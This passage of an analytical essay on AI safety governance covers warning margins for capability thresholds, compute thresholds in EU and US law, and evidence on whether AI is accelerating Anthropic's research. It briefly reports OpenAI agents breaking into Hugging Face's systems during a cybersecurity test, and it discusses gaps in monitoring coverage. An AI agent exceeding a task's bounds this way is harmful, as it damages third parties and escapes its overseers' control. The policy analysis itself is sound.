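This formula allows for steady exponential growth only. If models might also jump ahead of the trend by a factor of J, the warning level has to be lower by the same factor:

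W = X / (J × 2^((T+L)/d))

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take another three, so T + L is six months. The three doubling times below are close to METR's estimates for different periods.

| Doubling time | Divisor for six months | Warning level | With an allowance of two for jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 22 hours | 11 hours |
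| 4 months | 2.8 | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 88.6 days | 4.2 | 10 hours | 5 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours already exceeds the warning levels for the two faster rates, even without an allowance for jumps.

An allowance of two has the same effect as adding one doubling time to T + L. It wouldn't cover the eightfold jump that had a 10% chance in the earlier illustrative forecast. An allowance of eight at a four-month doubling time lowers the warning level to under two hours, a level frontier models passed in 2025. Under the formula, a developer allowing for jumps that large would in effect have to keep the safeguards ready all the time.

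Choosing the wrong doubling time is costly in both directions. The notice a developer actually gets is

notice = (T + L) × actual doubling time / assumed doubling time

With a planned six months, the results are as follows.

| Assumed doubling time | Notice if it is really 7 months | If it is really 4 months | If it is really 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
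| 4 months | 10.5 months | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 88.6 days | 14.4 months | 8.2 months | 6 months |

In the top right corner, the notice is shorter than the three months between tests, so a model could pass both the warning level and the threshold before its next test. In the bottom left corner, the safeguards are ready more than eight months early, which costs money but puts nobody at risk.

More frequent testing helps up to a point. At a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would raise the warning level from 14 hours to 20, so the developer could safely start work later. But T has to include the time a test takes. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that such studies are so slow that more powerful models are available before they finish.

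Preparation time is also easy to underestimate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its target date of 1 January 2027, but this one safeguard still took seven and a half months. With testing every three months and a four-month doubling time, T + L would be 10.5 months and the divisor about 6, so the warning level for a 40-hour threshold would be between six and seven hours.

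Using the formula also means assuming that the measured value is the true one. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so the model could already have passed 40 hours. A cautious developer could compare the upper end of the interval with the warning level. At current precision, though, that would trigger almost every warning, and the developer would do better to improve the test.

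### Cyber capability as a test case

AI capability in cybersecurity has accelerated and has crossed a capability threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months to 4.7, and that newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

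A developer who wanted six months for testing and preparation, and assumed a doubling time of 8 months, would have set the warning level at the threshold divided by 1.7. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that level would have given only three and a half months' notice, and six months' notice would have required dividing by 2.4. Newer models exceeded the revised trend, so the notice may have been even shorter. Dividing by a further 1.5 to allow for jumps would have made up for the change in doubling time, but not for all of the faster progress that followed.

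OpenAI's designations provide a rough check. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It designated Astra as Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. If its models followed AISI's 4.7-month trend, they gained about one and a half doublings in that time. A planner using the 8-month figure would have expected the same gain to take a year.

High served as a warning level for Critical, though OpenAI didn't design it with this formula. It gave barely enough notice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The stronger safeguards weren't finished, so the company had in effect run out of margin. It made up the difference by pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI concluded 25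 days later that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. It released Astra two days after that, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Seven months may also overstate the gap between the two levels. OpenAI only says that it "treated" the February model as High. If that was a precaution, the first model to truly reach High came later. Neither level corresponds to a stated task length, so this one episode can't confirm a particular divisor, but it does show that six months is a realistic period to plan for and that a year would have been too slow.

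### False alarms and late triggers

Widening the margin, the obvious response to a change of pace, can require more computing power and delay research, as OpenAI's experience with Astra shows. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Many research tasks were still on hold because they didn't meet the new security standard. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It expected users to be affected too, since the extra checks can interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

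A less visible drawback of precautionary designations is that they are much less persuasive to outsiders. Crossing a threshold was supposed to convince them that a danger had arrived, but a precautionary designation shows only that the developer can't rule it out. Anthropic found that its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models did well on most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high either. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that this uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

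This problem gets worse when models reach the top score on a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. As with METR's longest tasks, once a model reaches the top of the test, a developer can't use it to measure how much of the margin is left. Tests for a warning level need enough harder problems to remain useful up to the threshold.

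A late trigger can lead to harm that money can't undo. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. No margin below the Critical threshold would have been certain to prevent the break-in, because it came from a model that OpenAI had placed in a lower category. If a threshold is too high, a margin calculated from it will be wrong however carefully the developer estimates the doubling time.

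A simple rule can help in weighing the two kinds of error. Suppose that having safeguards a month too early costs E, that a month without needed safeguards costs K, and that p is the chance of being late under the current plan. Starting a month earlier is worthwhile if

p × K > (1 − p) × E, or p > E / (E + K)

If a month without needed safeguards is nine times as bad as a month with needless ones, the developer should keep widening the margin until the chance of being late falls to 10%. The previous section's illustrative forecast gave a 30% chance that the time horizon would go from 500 to 2,000 hours in three months or less. A developer with a threshold of 2,000 hours, a warning level of 500 and slightly more than three months of work to do would therefore have at least a 30% chance of being late. Its margin would be too narrow, even though the warning level is only a quarter of the threshold.

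The ratio of nine is only an example and is probably far too low for catastrophic harms. The company bears most of E, while the public would bear most of K, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a narrower margin than the public would want. This is a reason for outsiders to review the choice.

Stage-by-stage checks reduce the dependence on forecasts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A review before each stage catches a jump in capability whenever it happens, because the model can't move on until it passes. Reviews offer less protection during training, when the new capability first appears, so OpenAI now trains its frontier models without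 live internet access.

### Are the thresholds too vague or too easy to move?

Critics of these frameworks object that developers write the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them and can change them at any time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not specified its response to Critical capabilities and gave no details of its capability tests. Without a specified response, OpenAI had to define the necessary safeguards in a few weeks when Astra came close to the threshold, while it was also preparing to release the model. OpenAI then judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

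*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was also planning to change the framework. OpenAI proposed changing the safeguards, which it said needed to cover more of the training process. It did not move this threshold, although the timing looks suspicious. The definition of Critical that it applied to Astra in September 2026 is the one it published in April 2025. It also designated the model as Critical when a narrower reading of "many" hardened systems might have allowed it not to.

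Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often. In 2024 it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Between April and July 2026 it revised the automated-research threshold twice and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. It gave reasons each time, and some are convincing. A threshold that nobody can apply is of little use, and the 2024 checkpoint resembles the warning level derived above.

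Dropping the pledge is more serious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic replies that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It adds that one company may be unable to provide some protections its old policy envisaged. A RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state attackers found that the highest level of security it described was "currently not possible".

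In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI takes a middle position. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but it leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm. That depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the new policy leaves the public bearing more of the harm if a bad forecast makes the margin too narrow. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to stop if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, so it had a strong commercial reason to choose a wide margin and start on the safeguards early. The new policy weakens that incentive because it lets Anthropic continue in a close race and report the risk instead. Risk Reports can make up for some of the lost incentive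 if readers can see how much notice Anthropic expected, how much it got and what it did about the difference.

Publishing those numbers would also help with the complaint about moving thresholds. A developer has good reasons to revise a definition as it learns more, but outsiders can't easily tell such a revision from one made for convenience. If the developer applied both the old and new wording to its next model and published both results, readers could see whether the change affected the outcome.

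## Setting a compute threshold that keeps its meaning

Legislators use training compute to decide which models and companies a law covers, because a company can't reinterpret a number as easily as a phrase such as "significant help". They have mostly avoided definitions that only a developer can apply.

Compute is also known early, since a company has to reserve chips before training begins. The EU's AI Act relies on this in Recital 112 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*), which says a company should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for ones that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance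 of Artificial Intelligence*, call compute a good tool for this kind of regulation, but warn that progress in hardware and software will make it less effective.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's threshold is the lowest. As of 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

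Three US states set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that they took the figure from Executive Order 14110. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Law | Threshold | Takes effect | Provision for updates |
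|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Enforceable from August 2026 | Commission amends it when necessary |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Already in effect | Yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yearly report from 2029 |

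The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For Illinois, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirm that the Act signed on 6 July uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Senate's version of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts compute the same way as the other two states, adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

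In all three states, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a frontier safety framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Compute therefore determines which developers must set capability thresholds, but each developer decides where to set them.

### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different capability each year. As researchers find better algorithms, training a model to a given level takes fewer operations. If the requirement starts at C₀ and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

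compute needed = C₀ / gᵗ

The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. Its last column also shows how long it would take for the compute needed to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP, the US states' threshold, to 10²⁵, the EU's, for a capability that first appears at 10²⁶.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
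| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years |

These rates roughly span the published uncertainty. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). But the estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, and the compute needed to find software flaws or plan an attack might fall faster or more slowly.

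The range makes a large difference within a few years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match the original capability after three years with 1/27 of the threshold compute. If it falls by a factor of six, the developer could do so with 1/216.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect, because more and more models cross a fixed threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the 10²⁵ figure at a time when a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and only a handful of companies had models with systemic risk. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028.

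| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

They expect the yearly number of new models above each threshold to rise as well, so the totals grow faster and faster. They warn that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers.

By 2028, a fixed threshold may cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier and miss small models with the capabilities that worried legislators when they set it. Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because a higher one would miss more of the small models and a lower one would cover more of the models far from the frontier.

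### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

Steady drift is at least predictable. Changes in how developers build models can alter the relation between compute and capability much more abruptly.

Reasoning training is one example. The state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning, and the EU counts cumulative training compute, so this stage counts toward the threshold under both. But it yielded more capability per operation than enlarging the original training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because it focused more on reasoning training and used a smaller base model.

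Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then a better one with 8 × 10²⁵. It remains a "frontier developer" under California's law because it has trained a model above 10²⁶. But developers must publish a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so the company would have to publish one only for the weaker model. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, reports of serious incidents involving models below the threshold. Both models would still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

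Compute spent when people use a model is harder to deal with, because none of these laws count it. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. A given method stops helping at some point, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute probably couldn't make good use of most of it. But in a chart Ord reproduces from ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning tests, performance kept rising as compute grew 10,000-fold.

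If the law counted this compute toward the threshold, the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and its developer couldn't know the total before release. Ord suggests that the law might instead keep its main threshold and add a lower one for some smaller systems.

A model can also stay under the threshold through distillation, in which it learns from the outputs of a larger model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁵. The state laws count modifications to an earlier model, but a small model built from scratch isn't obviously a modification, so the larger run may not count towards the small model's total. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes a clause in New York's original law that covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute for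 distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended Act doesn't contain it.

Fine-tuning raises the question of whose compute counts. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company might use 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune another developer's model that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company has trained a frontier model if California adds the two amounts together, but it has used only one hundredth of the threshold if California counts just the company's own compute.

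An article in Lawfare points out that both readings have awkward results. On the first, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. On the second, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products near the frontier with little oversight. The article suggests counting the combined compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. This seems right, because the combined compute is a better indicator of what the model can do, while the duties should depend on who can reasonably carry them out.

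### Fixed, scheduled, relative and falling thresholds

Legislators can choose a threshold that changes over time. The illustration below shows the results after three years, starting with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a capability that takes exactly that much compute to train, and a largest training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run grows fourfold a year, the recent pace, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

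| Design | Threshold | Largest run as a multiple of threshold | Threshold as a multiple of compute for the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁵ | 640 | 27 |
| Doubles every year on a schedule | 8 × 10²⁵ | 80 | 216 |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 1,728 |
| Falls threefold every year | 3.7 × 10²³ | 17,280 | 1 |

The relative threshold stays close to the frontier, and the falling threshold stays at the original capability level. No single threshold can do both, because in this example the ratio between the two grows twelvefold every year.

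A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan for. A company can calculate years ahead whether a model will cross it, and an outsider with records of the chips used can check the calculation. But developers can also easily aim just below it. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a developer who planned a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could cut it to 9.9 × 10²⁵ and lose very little capability.

A scheduled threshold is nearly as predictable if the law publishes the formula. But someone has to forecast the right rate of change, and the law keeps using that rate even after the forecast has failed. Some bills have introduced a schedule indirectly, by adding a cost test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations that also cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an agency would have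 set the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million would have stayed the same. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million at first and prices fell by 30% a year, the cost test would raise the effective threshold to 2.9 × 10²⁶ after three years, without anyone having decided that models of that size had become safe.

A threshold relative to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload stable. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and expect it to catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A small agency could manage that number. But a company planning a run may not know whether the rule will cover its model, because competitors may train larger ones before it finishes and may keep their figures secret. A competitor's enormous run could also exempt every other company at once, although their models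 would be no less dangerous. If the rule used each year's largest run instead of the largest to date, a switch to smaller runs like GPT-5's would lower the threshold.

Some proposals for an international treaty favour a falling threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligent AI, proposed in *Time* magazine in 2023 a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. Of the four designs, only this one is meant to hold a capability constant, which suits a ban on building systems above some level of danger. It also becomes more intrusive every year. At 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, it would cover training runs thousands of times smaller than the largest, and inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies as well as a few large data centres.

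Setting the rate of decline is also difficult. If the law assumed threefold gains a year and the real rate were sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years, and the opposite mistake would make it eight times too low. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's old policy, as an alternative metric. Effective compute includes algorithmic efficiency, so a threshold based on it would adjust automatically to the real rate. But outsiders can count chips and hours much more easily than they can verify how efficient a company's secret algorithms are.

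### Hooker's critique and Heim and Koessler's defence

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that fixed thresholds are a poor way to govern AI. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her, "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so hard-coded thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Efficient algorithms, distillation and the use of compute at inference all support her argument.

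Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they defend it as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They think capability tests should then help determine which safeguards a model needs, and that regulators should update the threshold over time. They argue that no other available metric tracks capability and is also as practical for regulators.

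Much of the disagreement depends on which models one compares. Among models that developers train in the same year with similar methods, more compute usually means more capability, so a compute threshold can pick out the ones most worth testing. Compute is much less informative for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Hooker's critique is therefore strongest against a threshold that legislators leave unchanged for years, and Heim and Koessler's defence works only if someone keeps updating the threshold.

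If a filter catches a safe model, testing will show that the model is safe, at some cost, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. This favours setting the filter low. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ would mean testing 84 more models by the end of 2028. Suppose each test costs $2 million, or $168 million in total, and can prevent a billion-dollar disaster, which is about the size at which property damage counts as catastrophic under California's law. The lower threshold would pay for itself if there were more than a 17% chance that one of those 84 models would otherwise cause such a disaster. The chance needed would be far smaller if many lives were at stake.

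The EU's design is closest to the one Heim and Koessler recommend. A company can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The states' definitions allow neither. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays outside them until legislators change the definition, however clearly tests show the danger. The EU's power to add models helps only if someone finds out about those models, which is less likely when their developers don't have to notify anyone.

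The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes a more modest case for quantitative thresholds, arguing that they help keep a law proportionate and narrow and that governments use them in other fields despite their flaws. It agrees that they are particularly likely to become obsolete and need updating. This is a persuasive reason to set a threshold, but it makes the speed of revision crucial.

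### Revisions in 2026

The EU has been slow to update its threshold. Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it. Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July left the threshold at 10²⁵. They also didn't delay the duties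 on general-purpose models, as *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq, 2026) explains.

California has started its first review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026, and the department must send its recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report in August. The department can only recommend changes, so a report wouldn't move the threshold by itself. New York changed its definition before its law took effect. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 dropped the distillation clause and a $100 million cost test but kept the 10²⁶ threshold, making New York's definition match California's.

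Most of the pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold. France and Germany want this to ease the burden on local firms, while Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported revising it together with a way for companies to rebut the classification. A higher threshold fits the Commission's stated aim of singling out the most advanced models, but it fits less well with Article 51's reference to algorithmic improvements, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute. California's law has the same tension, since it directs reviewers to keep the definition at the frontier but includes opening findings that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in the future.

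Regulators could use two compute thresholds. A relative threshold would reserve audits and other expensive duties for the 15 or so largest new models each year. A much lower threshold, which officials would reduce as algorithms improved, would require only a notification and a short capability test. Small firms would face a modest cost, and the regulator might notice when a cheap model could do what only the most expensive models could do three years earlier.

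## Setting a threshold on the speed of progress

If the pace of progress doubles, a safety margin meant to last six months lasts only three. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a test of whether AI has sped up AI development enough to fit two years of progress into one. Naam describes this as the point "where AI doubles its pace of progress".

The threshold reflects a worry that AI systems could suddenly bring on dangerous capabilities by helping to build their successors. It is met only if the pace of progress doubles and AI is the cause. A chart of scores can provide evidence that the pace has doubled, but little evidence that AI caused it.

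### Measuring a change of slope

Anthropic measures its pace with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, it fits a line in two pieces to its models' scores:

before the breakpoint: score = a + bt

after the breakpoint: score = a + bt + c(t − τ)

slope ratio = (b + c) / b

Here t is time in years, τ is the breakpoint, b is the yearly gain before it and c is the extra yearly gain after it. Suppose the best model scores 150 at the breakpoint and scores had been rising by 15 points a year. On the old trend, the best model a year later would score 165. If it scores 180 instead, the slope ratio is 2, because the old trend would have taken two years to reach 180.

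A ratio of 2 is a large change when measured in time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If AECI points behave the same way, going from 15 to 30 points a year would raise the yearly increase in the time horizon from eightfold (three doublings) to 64-fold (six doublings).

### How long a change takes to show

A slope needs several models to estimate, so a developer learns about a change of pace only some time after it happens. As an illustration, suppose a company releases a model every two months and knows from a long record that its old slope was 15 points a year. Individual scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An analyst fits a new line to the releases since the change. The standard error of its slope is

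standard error = σ / (g × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

where σ is the scatter, g is the gap between releases in years and n is the number of releases.

| Releases since the change | Standard error, in points a year | Doubled pace: distance from old slope | 1.5-fold pace: distance from old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 1.2 standard errors | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

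If the analyst waits for a difference of two standard errors, it takes three releases to detect a doubling in the pace of progress and five to detect a 1.5-fold rise. Three releases span four months, and the first may come up to two months after the pace changes, so the lag is four to six months for a doubling. For a 1.5-fold rise, it is eight to ten months. In six months at the doubled pace, models would gain 15 points, or three doublings of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

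These are average results. With three releases, there is still about a 36% chance that noise will keep a true doubling below two standard errors. A fourth release reduces that chance to 4%. Releasing models more often hardly helps, because the analyst would need five monthly releases, which again span four months.

Setting a warning level at a ratio of 1.5 would not help much either, because the smaller change takes longer to detect. Showing that the ratio is above 2 is harder still. If the true ratio is 2.5, the slope exceeds the threshold by only 7.5 points a year, and the analyst needs five releases to establish that. If the true ratio is exactly 2, half of all estimates will fall below the threshold, however many models the company releases.

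The analyst in this example looks only at how fast the new scores rise, not at how high they are. If the date of the change were known, using the height as well would reveal a doubling of the pace after two releases, but a single jump in scores would then look like a faster pace.

### From a staff survey to slope ratios

Claude Mythos Preview raised that difficulty in April 2026. Its scores stood out from those of Anthropic's earlier public models, but one model is not enough to establish a slope.

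Until then, Anthropic's published case on automated research had relied heavily on other evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models. Its February 2026 Risk Report drew on this survey and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating research in any field was very low. In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, because the survey had too few respondents, its answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

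METR's more important objection was that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it. A developer that only asks whether a model can replace a researcher would miss that speedup. Anthropic did monitor internally for signs of acceleration, but the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

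By July, at least one METR researcher thought public data already implied a large effect. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model writes most of the lines. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

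Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR, which had also seen a private version of the Risk Report, thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

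METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. The lag in the table is only part of the delay, because somebody also has to examine the evidence and get permission to publish.

The system cards that followed the August report gave rising ratios, all below 2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5.

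### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October working with Anthropic's internal data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and how much code teams produced. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

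METR's estimate of 1.9 for the slope ratio since October 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, which is good evidence of some acceleration. But 2 is well inside the interval, so the scores don't establish whether the pace has doubled.

The confidence interval covers noise in the data but not every choice in the analysis. When METR varied those choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent speed-up came from a baseline that was too slow. For example, if Anthropic now gains 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 with an old pace of 15 points but only 1.45 with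 an old pace of 20.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is subjective, although Thezvi's summary calls it a confidence interval, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves.

The public can't check most of the evidence for that judgment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies speed up.

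That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker one to withhold the information an outsider needs to recalculate a slope: the date and score of each model, the expected noise, and the rule for choosing the breakpoint. Naam thinks the redactions are irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace, and points out that OpenAI has published month-by-month data on how well its models do real research tasks.

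### Was it a steeper slope or a single jump?

METR published a chart of AECI scores, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw it in several ways. In dprkay's reading, the chart fits a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Both METR and dprkay reject the idea that there was only a jump. The two readings differ in how much of the year's gain a planner should expect again next year.

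A jump in scores can easily be mistaken for a change of slope. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, with a single additional jump of 12 points in April. An analyst has scores for seven models released two months apart, from one October to the next. If the analyst fits a new line that starts on the old trend at the first October, the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1.95, although the underlying pace never changed. Fitting only the releases from April onward would give the correct ratio of 1, but the estimate would rest on just four models.

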